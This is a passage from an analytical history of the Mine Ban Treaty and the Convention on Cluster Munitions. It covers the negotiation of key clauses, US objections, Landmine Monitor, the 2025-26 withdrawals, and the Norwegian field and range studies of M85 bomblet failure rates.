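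Blagden also set a high bar by asking whether mines had decided wars, because few weapons do so alone. A commander may want a mine only to delay an attack by an hour. But the study's main claim, that armies had never checked whether the mines worked, was hard to rebut. The study found no published historical analysis by any professional military organisation, and it invited readers to send evidence against its conclusions. After the ICRC published it in 1996 with the officers' endorsement, governments could no longer present the military case for mines as common knowledge among soldiers.

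A second meeting, in Manila in July 1997, showed the limits of agreement among officers and analysts. The signatories, who included the retired American lieutenant general Robert Gard, softened one of the Geneva findings to say that border minefields had "not always" stopped infiltration. Several participants also thought that India and Pakistan had laid, mapped and cleared mines properly in their wars. The Chinese and South Korean participants did not sign, and preferred to move towards restrictions step by step.

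### From Austria's first draft to the adopted text

Austria's successive drafts make it possible to follow most of the clauses.

| Clause | First draft, late 1996 | Adopted text, September 1997 | Who pressed for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | Mines "designed" to be exploded by a person; anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices excluded | The ICRC and ICBL wanted "primarily" removed; the exclusion came from a statement by Germany and more than 20 other delegations |
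| Stockpiles | Destroy within one year, with one more on request | Destroy within four years | Chile, Spain and Finland wanted much longer |
| Mines in the ground | Clear within five years, with two more on request | Clear within ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten | The ICRC proposed the extensions |
| Mines kept for training | Any number, if registered | The "minimum number absolutely necessary" | Italy wanted a specific limit |
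| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, with no effect until any war the state is fighting ends | Mexico wanted withdrawal to have no effect during a war |
| Reservations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Several states tried to delete or weaken the ban |

The word "primarily" was dropped from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the second draft, in March 1997. Opinion had been evenly divided a month earlier, but more and more of the states leading the process had come to want a clearer definition. Many anti-vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, a second fuze that kills anyone who tries to lift or disarm them. Without "primarily", somebody could argue that this made them anti-personnel mines, and many states had wanted the word in order to exempt them. Austria therefore added a sentence saying that such a mine is not an anti-personnel mine merely because it has the device.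 It took the sentence from a statement explaining what "primarily" was supposed to mean in the 1996 protocol.

That made the definition of an anti-handling device important. The 1996 protocol described a device that activates when a person tries "to tamper with the mine". On the second day in Oslo, the United Kingdom proposed a longer phrase. The adopted text, as published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, reads "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine". "Disturb" covers more than "tamper", so it exempts more devices, but "intentionally" narrows the exemption by leaving out fuzes that go off when somebody brushes against them by accident.

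The test depends on the victim's intention, which no fuze can detect. Several states said that a mine sensitive enough to explode from an "innocent act", such as a mere touch, should count as an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC agreed and promised to watch how manufacturers responded. The treaty does not specify how much force an innocent touch involves, so designers have no figure to work to.

The treaty still defines the weapon by its design, as the laser protocol does, but on Australia's initiative, negotiators accepted that it also covers devices improvised or adapted to work as anti-personnel mines. Canada's implementing law explicitly covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person. Australia also proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, but this failed, partly because nobody believed that such a mine existed or was in development.

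The retention clause allows states to keep mines for training in detection and clearance, and the cluster munition treaty later repeated its wording. Italy could not get a number into the text. Several states declared when they adopted the treaty what they thought the clause meant. Canada expected to keep around 1,500 mines, the Netherlands 2,000, and Germany "thousands, not tens of thousands". Nobody objected, but these declarations bind states less firmly than a number in the article would have. States must report every year how many mines they keep, so outsiders can at least see the totals.

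Austria copied the treaty's ban on reservations from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a state that joins has to accept all of it. States could still record how they understood a clause. The treaty forbids a member to "assist" anyone in a banned activity, and it has no joint-operations clause to say what that means for allies. Canada had promoted a treaty without exceptions, but when it ratified, it in effect wrote itself a small joint-operations clause by declaring that merely taking part in a UN operation alongside a state that used mines would not count as assistance.

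### What the United States asked for

The United States joined the Ottawa Process only on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference. Leklem reports in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that it brought a list of changes it wanted in the treaty. Its delegation proposed at least three amendments on the conference's opening day.

One proposal would have exempted activities in support of a UN command where that command had concluded an armistice. The wording was general but written with Korea in mind. American and South Korean troops there faced a million North Korean soldiers, 27 miles from Seoul, and the mines lay in a strip with no villages or civilians. This was probably the best case anyone made for keeping the weapon, since the usual humanitarian objection hardly applied. The other delegations discussed it at length and decided they could not accept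 an exception. Had they agreed, other states with dangerous borders could have claimed the same treatment. One state asked for a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, and the conference rejected this because it thought any exception would undermine the treaty. Maslen and Herby do not name the state, but Velin records that Venezuela held this position.

The Americans also wanted to keep a system that scatters anti-tank mines mixed with anti-personnel mines, which stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. They first sought a direct exemption, then proposed to call the anti-personnel mines anti-handling devices, which one negotiator compared to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The change would have required the definition to cover a device "near" an anti-tank mine, and nobody could say what "near" meant.

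President Clinton complained, correctly, that the treaty explicitly allowed other countries' anti-tank systems, which suited European armies. But the anti-handling devices in those systems threaten someone who interferes with the anti-tank mine, whereas the American mines would have threatened anyone who walked past it. Clinton argued more persuasively that the American mines destroyed or deactivated themselves after the battle, which is the approach of the 1996 protocol. The majority in Oslo had already decided that this was not enough.

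The third American request was for more time to comply. The conference considered letting any state defer its obligations for a fixed period, which Japan supported, but the Americans did not think this went far enough, and the conference dropped it. Late in the talks the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton about the United States giving up every demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the most committed governments denounced the idea. RFE/RL (1997) reports that on 17 September the head of the American delegation, Eric Newsom, announced that the delegation had not found support for allowing mines in Korea for nine more years or for exempting certain types of mine.

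The Americans also wanted a right to withdraw if attacked. The conference adopted nearly the opposite rule, because several states feared that governments would leave during a war, when the ban matters most. Delegates had little reason to compromise on any of these points because they expected China and Russia to stay out whatever the text said. Concessions would have gained only the American signature and weakened the rule for everyone else. A senior diplomat disagreed, telling Velin that the loose definition and verification had alienated Russia, China and India.

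In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) said that landmines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year. But he refused to sign the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the safety of American troops, and ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to the mines by 2003, or by 2006 in Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States has never joined it.

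### Campaigners as monitors

Negotiators disagreed about how closely states should check one another's compliance. Germany wanted something close to arms-control inspection. Mexico opposed verification altogether, and the ICRC urged states not to let the question hold up the ban. The compromise relies on annual reports that governments write on their own compliance. A majority of member states can also send a fact-finding mission, although almost no delegation in Oslo expected that to happen.

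In 1998 campaigners were already planning what Maslen and Herby call a "citizen-based monitoring mechanism". This became Landmine Monitor, an annual survey of each country's mine policy, use, stockpiles, clearance and casualties. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) is the 27th edition. Human Rights Watch, Humanity & Inclusion and Mines Action Canada are among the organisations behind it.

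The same coalition campaigns for the treaty and reports on it, which is a conflict of interest, but its treatment of Ukraine is somewhat reassuring. Many supporters of the ban sympathise with Ukraine, a treaty member fighting off an invasion. Landmine Monitor (2025) still called Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty unlawful, and the United Nations account of the report mentions signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025. However, the Monitor cannot compel a government to respond to its findings or admit investigators.

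Its 2026 edition counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines, while ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. The total shows that mines still do great harm, but it is not evidence about the European withdrawals, because the first of them took effect only in the last days of 2025.

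### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that all five have now left, Poland last, on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. Four of the five states had attended the Oslo conference only as observers, and Finland had told the conference that it would not sign for the time being.

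The governments gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as their reason. Russia is not a member of the treaty and has used anti-personnel mines extensively in the war, so a neighbour that keeps to the ban gives up a weapon that its most likely attacker uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* describes armies using the mines to protect their own troops from an advance and to push attackers into places where defenders can fire on them. Small states expecting an attack by a larger army have an interest in both.

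At least 22 member states, the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the withdrawals. Others responded with military arguments. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, Tollefsen and Evans argue that new technology and the conditions of modern war have made the mines much less relevant. Both run weapons-related units at the ICRC, which has opposed the mines since 1994. Ten officers from eight countries, including Ukraine and the United States, were brought together in 2004 to review the ICRC study and also found its conclusions still valid.

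In June 2004 Lithuania's foreign ministry invited Blagden to address a meeting in Vilnius. Blagden told the audience about moving from teaching how useful mines were to advising against them, and called the change "quite a conversion" (*Anti-personnel Landmines*, 2004).

Neither side has settled whether anti-personnel mines are militarily useful. Blagden's 1996 study of 26 conflicts predates cheap drones, which can watch a minefield and so remove some of the labour that made minefields expensive. But drones can also detect an attack and direct artillery onto it, and the study had already suggested surveillance as a substitute for mines. Finland and its neighbours have disciplined armies, known borders and time to keep records, so they meet more of the study's conditions than most users have. They cannot guarantee a short war, however, and if the front moved, they would probably lose control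 of their minefields and their own civilians would return to mined land.

The treaty's terms also shaped how the five left. The treaty forbids reservations, so a member could not stay in it and exempt a strip of border. A withdrawal cannot take effect during a war, so a government that feared an attack had to leave before one came. The withdrawal clause stops states from abandoning the ban in wartime, as its drafters intended, but it gives them a reason to leave early.

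Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave the treaty this way. On 21 July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations until the war ended, arguing that a state may do so during an international armed conflict. Landmine Monitor, Human Rights Watch, Canada and the UN reject this argument. The treaty's members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, and a right to suspend the ban in wartime would make the treaty's limit on wartime withdrawal pointless. The objection is very strong as a reading of the text, but it does not solve Ukraine's military problem, and the treaty gives Ukraine no lawful way to use the mines before the war ends.

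The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty still have rules to follow. Any that have accepted the CCW's 1996 protocol must make their mines detectable, fence and monitor those that do not self-destruct, and clear them when the fighting stops. Maslen and Herby described that protocol in 1998 as the minimum for states that kept using mines.

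## Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2026

Cluster munitions can kill people for years after a war, because some of their submunitions are left unexploded on the ground. During its 34-day war with Hezbollah in summer 2006, Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, according to an estimate drawn from Israeli press reports. The mine action centre there thought about a quarter had failed, which would have left about a million duds.

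Around 30 countries were calling for action on cluster munitions, but the CCW had done little. On 17 November 2006 Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would hold its own conference, as Disarmament Diplomacy reports. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, backed a declaration promising to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording left governments room to argue that their own cluster munitions did not cause such harm.

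### How the M85 works

Much of the argument concerned the M85, a submunition (or "bomblet") that Israel Military Industries developed because older American types failed so often. It weighs 292 grams and is 42 millimetres wide, and a 155-millimetre artillery shell holds 49 of them. When it explodes, it drives a jet of copper through at least 10 centimetres of armour and throws out about 1,200 metal fragments. Its self-destruct mechanism, a backup fuze meant to detonate it if the main fuze fails, gave it a reputation as the most reliable bomblet of its kind.

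The gun crew sets a timer so that the shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A small charge pushes the bomblets out through the shell's base, and the shell's spin throws them outwards. Each bomblet trails a ribbon that drags in the air and unscrews the firing pin. This frees a slide inside the fuze, and the spin moves the slide sideways until the detonator sits under the pin, which arms the bomblet. When the bomblet hits the ground, the pin should drop onto the detonator and set off the main charge.

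The moving slide also lights a slow-burning fuse. If the landing does not set off the bomblet, the fuse should fire the detonator about 15 seconds after being lit, usually five to seven seconds after impact.

The backup therefore shares two weaknesses with the main fuze. If the ribbon tears or the slide jams, the bomblet never arms and neither fuze can work. Both fuzes also depend on the same detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) identified at least 20 things that could go wrong before the bomblet was armed.

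### Three versions of the exemption

By 2007 hardly any government in the Oslo talks defended older submunitions without a self-destruct mechanism, and the dispute was about newer ones. An informal British paper proposed banning only submunitions without a fail-safe mechanism. Other governments wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. Officials liked both ideas because they could apply them by checking the design or asking the manufacturer for its test results.

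Germany proposed a third version in the CCW in May 2007. It would have banned cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more, counting only duds that had armed. King and colleagues gave an example in which testers fire 5,000 bomblets and 350 fail, a failure rate of 7%. If only 35 of the 350 had armed, the dangerous dud rate is 0.7%, and the weapon passes with 350 unexploded bomblets on the ground. Israel Military Industries used this kind of measure when it gave the M85 a rate of 0.06%.

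Governments were already relying on such figures. Norway told a CCW meeting in 2004 that it would accept no more than 1% duds in any terrain or climate. When British forces fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert working there usually found two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%, but nobody kept systematic records. Human Rights Watch thought the promise of a low failure rate had made British troops less careful about where they fired.

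### Counting duds in Lebanon

Colin King, a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, wrote the 2007 study with Ove Dullum, chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Grethe Østern, an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, which cleared mines and campaigned for a ban. Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the drive for a treaty, paid for the work, and the editor came from Landmine Action, another campaign group. The defence laboratory's involvement gave the study some protection against bias, because the laboratory advised the Norwegian army, and cluster shells made up 40% of Norway's artillery ammunition.

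The researchers identified 107 places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired either the M85 or a near-identical bomblet without the backup. They confirmed 19 as M85 sites and studied six in detail. Israel had not released its firing data, so the team worked out how many shells had landed at each place from the pattern of impacts and the parts left behind, such as empty casings and base units. Each shell carried 49 bomblets. Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure.

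| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

CBU 805 is an area of olive trees and cactus around a house near the village of Aytarun. The owner had not been able to use the land since the war. The clearance team found six M85 duds, and Lebanese soldiers had earlier removed 11 more from positions that the researchers could establish. Three shells had opened and left their base units on the site, and a fourth was buried unopened 1.5 metres deep. The researchers excluded the fourth shell and divided the 17 duds by the 147 bomblets from the other three, which gives a failure rate of 11.6%. One of the 17 might have come from the buried shell, which would lower the rate to 10.9%.

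At a failure rate of 1%, three shells should leave one or two duds. If each bomblet failed independently, the chance of 17 or more duds would be less than one in a trillion. At that rate, Israel would have had to fire about 35 shells at the site to leave 17 duds, and the ground showed no sign of that many shells.

The three sites together produced 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. The sample is small, at eight shells, and skewed, because clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds. If the true failure rate were 1%, about three shells in five would leave no duds and so go unreported. Counting only the other shells would raise the apparent rate to about 2.6%, which is still well short of 10.7%.

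Another possible defence of the M85 is that the Lebanese bomblets dated from 1990 and were several years older than Norway's. King and colleagues thought the difference was too small to matter in well-kept ammunition, although they accepted that slow-burning fuses age faster than other parts. Other conditions favoured the weapon, because professional crews who were not under fire had fired it onto mostly hard ground in good weather.

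The figures were also lower because the researchers excluded shells that failed to open properly. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells opened too near the ground or not at all and left 43 duds. Including them would have raised the site's dud rate to 49 out of 196, or 25%. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of the bomblet's own reliability, but all 49 duds are a danger to farmers.

The M85 still did much better than the American bomblets in Lebanon. The study could not establish how much of the difference came from the backup fuze and how much from better design, newer stock or careful manufacture.

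### Why hard ground hid the problem

In 2005 the British tested their M85 bomblets on a Norwegian range and found that 2.3% failed. Norway's own stock had a failure rate of 2.04% in a test. Both rates were above Norway's 1% limit, so the defence minister ordered a larger trial. In the autumn of 2006 soldiers fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 bomblets, at a flat field of sand and gravel in the mountains at Hjerkinn. Sensors recorded the time and place of each explosion. There were 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%.

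The bomblets' failure rate in the trial depended on the size of the powder charge used to fire the shell. With a smaller charge, 58 of 6,272 bomblets failed, or 0.92%. With a larger one, 46 of 3,136 failed, or 1.47%, because a faster shell spins faster and its bomblets suffer more damage as they leave it. British, German, Israeli and Swiss guns with longer barrels could use an even larger charge, which the trial did not test.

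The sensors also showed which fuze had set off each bomblet. The backup self-destruct mechanism caused only 26 of the 9,304 explosions. It failed in another nine bomblets, which had armed but did not explode. The trial had therefore tested the backup only 35 times, and it worked in 74% of those cases. The other 95 duds had never armed, so the backup could not have worked.

Gravel caused this because it is hard enough for the main fuze to work almost every time. Mud, snow or thick grass cushions the landing, so more bomblets rely on the backup. Suppose soft ground made the main fuze fail in 10% of bomblets. A backup that works 74% of the time would leave 2.6% of all bomblets unexploded, and the 1% that never arm would bring the total to about 3.6%. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally had armed fully, so both their fuzes had failed.

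The Norwegian laboratory also tested the idea that unarmed duds are safe. Its staff put them in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling or transport. They expected the duds not to explode, but 18 of the 93 M85s did, along with 14 of 40 bomblets of another type. A single hammer blow could arm an M85. These results badly damaged the German proposal, and they were more credible because they surprised the people who designed the test.

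### What it takes to prove a rate below 1%

A government that limits the failure rate of bomblets to 1% has to decide how many to test. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, each bomblet would have a 0.99 chance of exploding, and the chance that all *n* bomblets in a test exploded would be 0.99ⁿ. Statisticians usually want that chance to be below 5%, which first happens at 299 bomblets, when it is 4.95%. The tester therefore needs 299 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

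Each dud makes the test longer. King and colleagues calculated that a tester needs 473 bomblets if one fails, 628 if two fail and 773 if three fail. In a test of 10,000, no more than 83 may fail. Norway's 104 duds from 9,408 bomblets were too many. The better result, 58 duds from 6,272 bomblets, does not prove a rate below 1% either, because bomblets with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would produce a result at least that good about three times in ten. Proving the manufacturer's figure of 0.06% would take 4,992 bomblets with no armed duds.

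These are minimum numbers, because the formula treats each bomblet as a separate trial. A sample of 299 bomblets fits in seven shells, and the 49 in each shell tend to fail together because they have the same spin and land on the same ground. The formula also applies only to the conditions of the test. Firing another 10,000 bomblets at gravel would give a more precise figure for gravel, but not for other ground. The same limit applies to any system, including AI, that engineers test in one setting and soldiers use in another.

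A treaty based on a failure rate would have needed agreed test methods, inspections and published data, which few governments or manufacturers would have accepted. Even at a 1% failure rate, the four million submunitions used in Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds, endangering people who lived near the targets.

### The five conditions in Article 2(2)(c)

The study came out in December 2007, five months before the treaty conference opened in Dublin. New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, led the talks on what counted as a cluster munition. On 23 May 2008 he circulated a text that exempted a munition only if it had a limited number of submunitions, could hit a point target, and had both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. None of these conditions was a maximum failure rate.

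Delegations debated the text three days later, as the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows. Costa Rica, Mexico, Honduras, Burkina Faso and others wanted to delete the exemption. Lebanon had sponsored the deletion but would not insist on it. Norway proposed adding a minimum weight, and France, Sweden and the ICRC supported this. The ICRC argued that without a minimum weight, manufacturers could make up for the limit on numbers in other ways. Germany suggested adding the word "all" so that nobody could claim that meeting one condition was enough.

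The *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, adopted at the Dublin Diplomatic Conference in 2008, includes both changes. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from the definition of a cluster munition only if it has all five characteristics below, and the M85 has none of them.

| Condition | Argument over it in Dublin | The M85 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Spain called the number arbitrary | 49 in a shell |
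| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | Norway proposed a weight limit; Finland, Slovakia and Spain opposed it | 292 grams |
| Each can detect and engage a single target object | The draft said "point target", which Morocco found too vague | No sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Japan thought a mechanical one was enough | A burning fuse |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Slovakia objected to insisting on electronics | None |

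The conditions deal with different dangers. If 10% of submunitions failed, a shell with nine of them would leave about one dud, compared with about five from a shell of M85s. Submunitions that find their own targets do not need to cover a whole field with explosions. Self-deactivation permanently runs down a part such as a battery, so a dud cannot work later. An inspector can check the number and weight of the submunitions without firing trials.

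Governments had an interest in which weapons the treaty would ban. Germany's SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each release two target-seeking submunitions, are the usual examples of weapons that meet the conditions. Germany, France and Sweden all supported MacKay's text. Spain complained that it favoured one technology over others. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Dublin Conference Update* (2008) lists Denmark, Finland, Japan, Slovakia and Spain as the countries that found the text too strict. King and colleagues had named all of these except Japan as makers or owners of small self-destructing bomblets. But Norway and Austria, which also owned such bomblets, wanted a strict rule.

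Campaigners had wanted no exemption. The Coalition said that if there had to be one, it should be "clear, unambiguous and restrictive". Once the text was final, the Coalition argued that the excluded weapons did not have the effects of cluster munitions, so the treaty banned all cluster munitions and not just the bad ones. This is fair for the M85 and similar weapons, but harder to confirm for the exempted weapons, because nobody had presented field evidence about them. Laos, Jamaica and the Democratic Republic of Congo asked for such evidence in the debate. King and colleagues had already noted that firing enough sensor-fuzed weapons to get a reliable failure rate would be prohibitively expensive.

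Austria wanted the definition to depend on a weapon's effects, and wanted governments to report on new weapons they considered exempt. The adopted test depends on design, though the clause says its five conditions exist "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from duds. A lawyer could use those words against a weapon that met all five conditions and still littered a village with duds.

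### How much the study decided

Østern later wrote in *M85 study revisited* that the report informed the negotiations and that the treaty did not exempt self-destructing submunitions. Østern co-wrote the report and is not a neutral witness, but the record gives this account some independent support. In 2007 the United Kingdom had proposed exempting submunitions with a fail-safe mechanism. In Dublin it argued that exempted weapons should be able to hit a point target or guide themselves, and on 28 May the prime minister withdrew all British cluster munitions from service. Slovakia was the only country in the 26 May debate to ask for a broad exemption based on reliability.

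The evidence for the study's influence is limited. Norway and Austria had already suspended use of their M85s when it came out. Britain had its own 2.3% test result and faced a vigorous campaign at home. No delegate named the study in the recorded debate of 26 May, although the Coalition wrote that it had already presented considerable evidence against a reliability test. The study probably made the 1% exemption much harder to defend, because opponents now had counts from the field while supporters had only test results. It had less influence on the five conditions that replaced the exemption, which governments negotiated.

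### Other exemptions the conference considered

Ireland proposed that the convention cover bomblets released from containers that stay attached to an aircraft, which a definition limited to munitions that open in flight could have missed. The Coalition and the ICRC agreed, and Article 1 now covers these bomblets.

An exemption for air defence weapons survived in narrower form. MacKay explained that the idea had come up in informal talks, where nobody had opposed it. Norway called its wording "somewhat peculiar", and Mexico, Panama and Botswana questioned it. The ICRC thought such weapons should have to meet the same conditions as the rest. Australia suggested replacing "air defence systems" with "air defence munition", and the adopted text covers only a munition "designed exclusively for an air defence role". The record of the debate does not show who first asked for the exemption.

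Governments that owned cluster munitions also wanted a period in which they could keep using them. Germany held talks on this and reported that supporters might accept restrictions, such as allowing use only to defend their own territory. Most delegations opposed the period, and the final treaty does not include one. The treaty does give governments eight years to destroy their stocks, with extensions of up to four years at a time.

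The retention clause, Article 3(6), repeats the mine treaty's limit of the "minimum number absolutely necessary" for training, and also covers the development of counter-measures. The Coalition warned that states had already disagreed about what the phrase meant. It said most understood it to mean hundreds or thousands, not hundreds of thousands, and asked governments to put a figure on the record in Dublin. None did so in that session. However, a state that keeps any cluster munitions must report each year on their type, quantity and lot numbers and on how it has used them, so outsiders can at least notice an unusually large stock.

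### Article 21 and fighting beside the United States

The hardest argument was about joint operations with allies outside the treaty. Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. A British or Canadian officer planning an operation with American forces might therefore break the treaty if the Americans used cluster munitions. The United Kingdom pointed out that its criminal law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as an accessory. The mine treaty had no clause on joint operations with non-members, and Canada had addressed the problem in its own declaration.

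Christine Schraner, a Swiss ambassador, drafted a joint-operations clause, which delegates debated on the morning of 26 May. According to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Tenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Argentina objected that governments had first asked for protection only from the ban on assisting, while the draft made an exception to the whole of Article 1. Mexico wanted no clause at all. Australia disliked a limit on "expressly" requesting the use of cluster munitions because it could cause problems on the battlefield. The Coalition accepted that soldiers needed protection from prosecution but objected to a passage on hosting foreign forces because it might allow American stockpiles on members' territory. It also said other countries should not negotiate for the United States, which was not taking part.

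A new draft that afternoon dropped the passage on hosting. The Coalition thought it was an improvement, but the United Kingdom and Canada wanted to go back to the earlier version. The adopted Article 21 does not mention hosting. It allows members to take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is within their "exclusive control". They must also tell their allies about their obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

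The word "exclusive" narrows the prohibition considerably. Suppose an officer from a member state calls for air support, and an allied commander chooses cluster bombs. The request is lawful because the officer did not ask for a particular weapon. Even an officer who named the weapon could argue that the ally had the final say. In a coalition, one country seldom has exclusive control over another country's bombs, so the prohibition will seldom apply.

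On 28 May the conference president presented the treaty as a package that delegations could not amend. Zambia accepted it for the African group despite disliking some of the wording. Austria doubted that Article 21 was the best text available, according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). The Coalition called Article 21 "the only stain on the Convention" because it did not clearly ban deliberate assistance, but decided not to press for changes, since reopening the text might have made it worse.

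Without Article 21, the clause on cooperation with allies, some NATO members might have stayed out of the treaty, since Germany and the Netherlands had called such a clause essential. Their absence would have left more stockpiles in service, including those that France and the United Kingdom were giving up. Campaigners had field evidence, such as counts of duds, to support their case on the weapon itself, and they won that argument. They lost on cooperation with allies, a political question that this evidence could not resolve.

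### The rival CCW protocol of 2011

The United States, Russia, China and other large owners of cluster munitions did not join the Dublin treaty. Several preferred a protocol to the CCW, where they could block anything they disliked. CCW members negotiated for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text, then continued for three more years. A draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2010) defined cluster munitions broadly but put the exclusions in a technical annex, where a reader could easily miss them.

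The draft protocol that reached the CCW's review conference in November 2011 banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Manufacture dates are easy to check, and the ban would have covered some very old and unreliable stocks held by countries that would never accept the Dublin treaty. But the year of manufacture does not reliably predict how many bomblets will fail. The M85 bomblets that failed about one time in ten in Lebanon dated from 1990, so the ban would not have covered them.

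Many states in the Dublin treaty, together with the ICRC and the Coalition, opposed the protocol. They argued it would give legal approval to weapons the treaty had just banned. Supporters replied that a weak rule for the largest owners was better than none. The conference ended without agreement, and the CCW has never adopted a protocol on cluster munitions. The supporters had a reasonable point about old stockpiles, since no other treaty covers them. But a protocol accepting most modern cluster munitions would have given any government that wanted to leave the Dublin treaty a respectable alternative.

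### Lithuania leaves, and the study returns

In Dublin, Lithuania said it wanted a stronger text. In September 2023 it joined other members in condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor", as Just Security notes. In July 2024 its parliament voted to leave the treaty, by 103 votes to one with four abstentions, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such treaties matter only when everyone follows them, and that Russia does not.

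The treaty's withdrawal rules resemble the mine treaty's and require a departing member to explain its reasons in full (Lex International, 2024). Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The ICRC said no state had ever before withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. The five withdrawals from the mine treaty began a few months later.

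Besides the military threat, Lithuania cited "significant advancements in the technology and precision of cluster munitions" in its notice, and promised to buy versions with better safety and self-destruct features. Governments had made a similar argument for the M85 in 2007. But the treaty already allowed Lithuania to buy munitions that met the five conditions, so the government presumably wants ones that fail at least one of them.

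Norwegian People's Aid reissued the 2007 study in September 2025 with a new foreword. *M85* (2025) rejects the Lithuanian claim and argues that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It contends that small submunitions always involve a compromise between reliability and effect. It also answers the objection that every weapon leaves duds. If 10% of 500 single-warhead ATACMS missiles failed, there would be 50 duds. At the same failure rate, 500 missiles of the cluster version, each carrying 950 submunitions, would leave 47,500. The foreword recommends alternatives, including sensor-fuzed weapons, which campaigners in Dublin had wanted the treaty to ban as well.

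The physical reasoning is sound, because mud and vegetation cushion any light bomblet. But the study's evidence comes from one bomblet with a mechanical fuze, and its prediction covers only similar mechanical designs. It does not show how a bomblet with an electronic fuze would perform. Norwegian People's Aid acknowledged this gap in early 2026, when it invited bids for a *Study of the contemporary types of cluster munitions with self-destruct mechanisms* and explained that no independent public analysis showed how the newer mechanisms work in the field. The invitation mentions a reported American purchase of Israeli cluster munitions that supposedly fail less than 1% of the time. Lithuania has the weaker case, since it is asking others to accept a lower standard and cites no field data. Still, the claim that no better submunitions exist goes further than the published evidence.

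Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, both used the weapons in 2024 and 2025, and the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Members of the convention cleared more than 100 square kilometres of contaminated land in 2024, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). In September 2026 they met in Laos, one of the countries with the most unexploded submunitions, and condemned all use of the weapons.

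Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) reports that, after the meeting, the head of Cambodia's mine action centre said Thai forces had fired six to seven million submunitions into Cambodia, including M85s. This is one side's claim, published by its state news agency. If clearance teams confirm that M85s are there, they could repeat the Lebanese count on different terrain.

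## Two kinds of non-binding declaration: explosive weapons in towns and military AI

An inspector can check whether a munition meets the five conditions of the cluster munitions treaty, but the largest owners of these weapons never accepted the treaty. A political declaration would commit them to less because it creates no legal duty. Ireland spent almost three years drafting one on the bombing and shelling of towns, and campaigners took part. The texts on military AI originated differently, and many of their themes also appear in a policy that the Pentagon wrote for its own staff. Governments then endorsed broad principles at a series of summits.

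### Ireland's consultations

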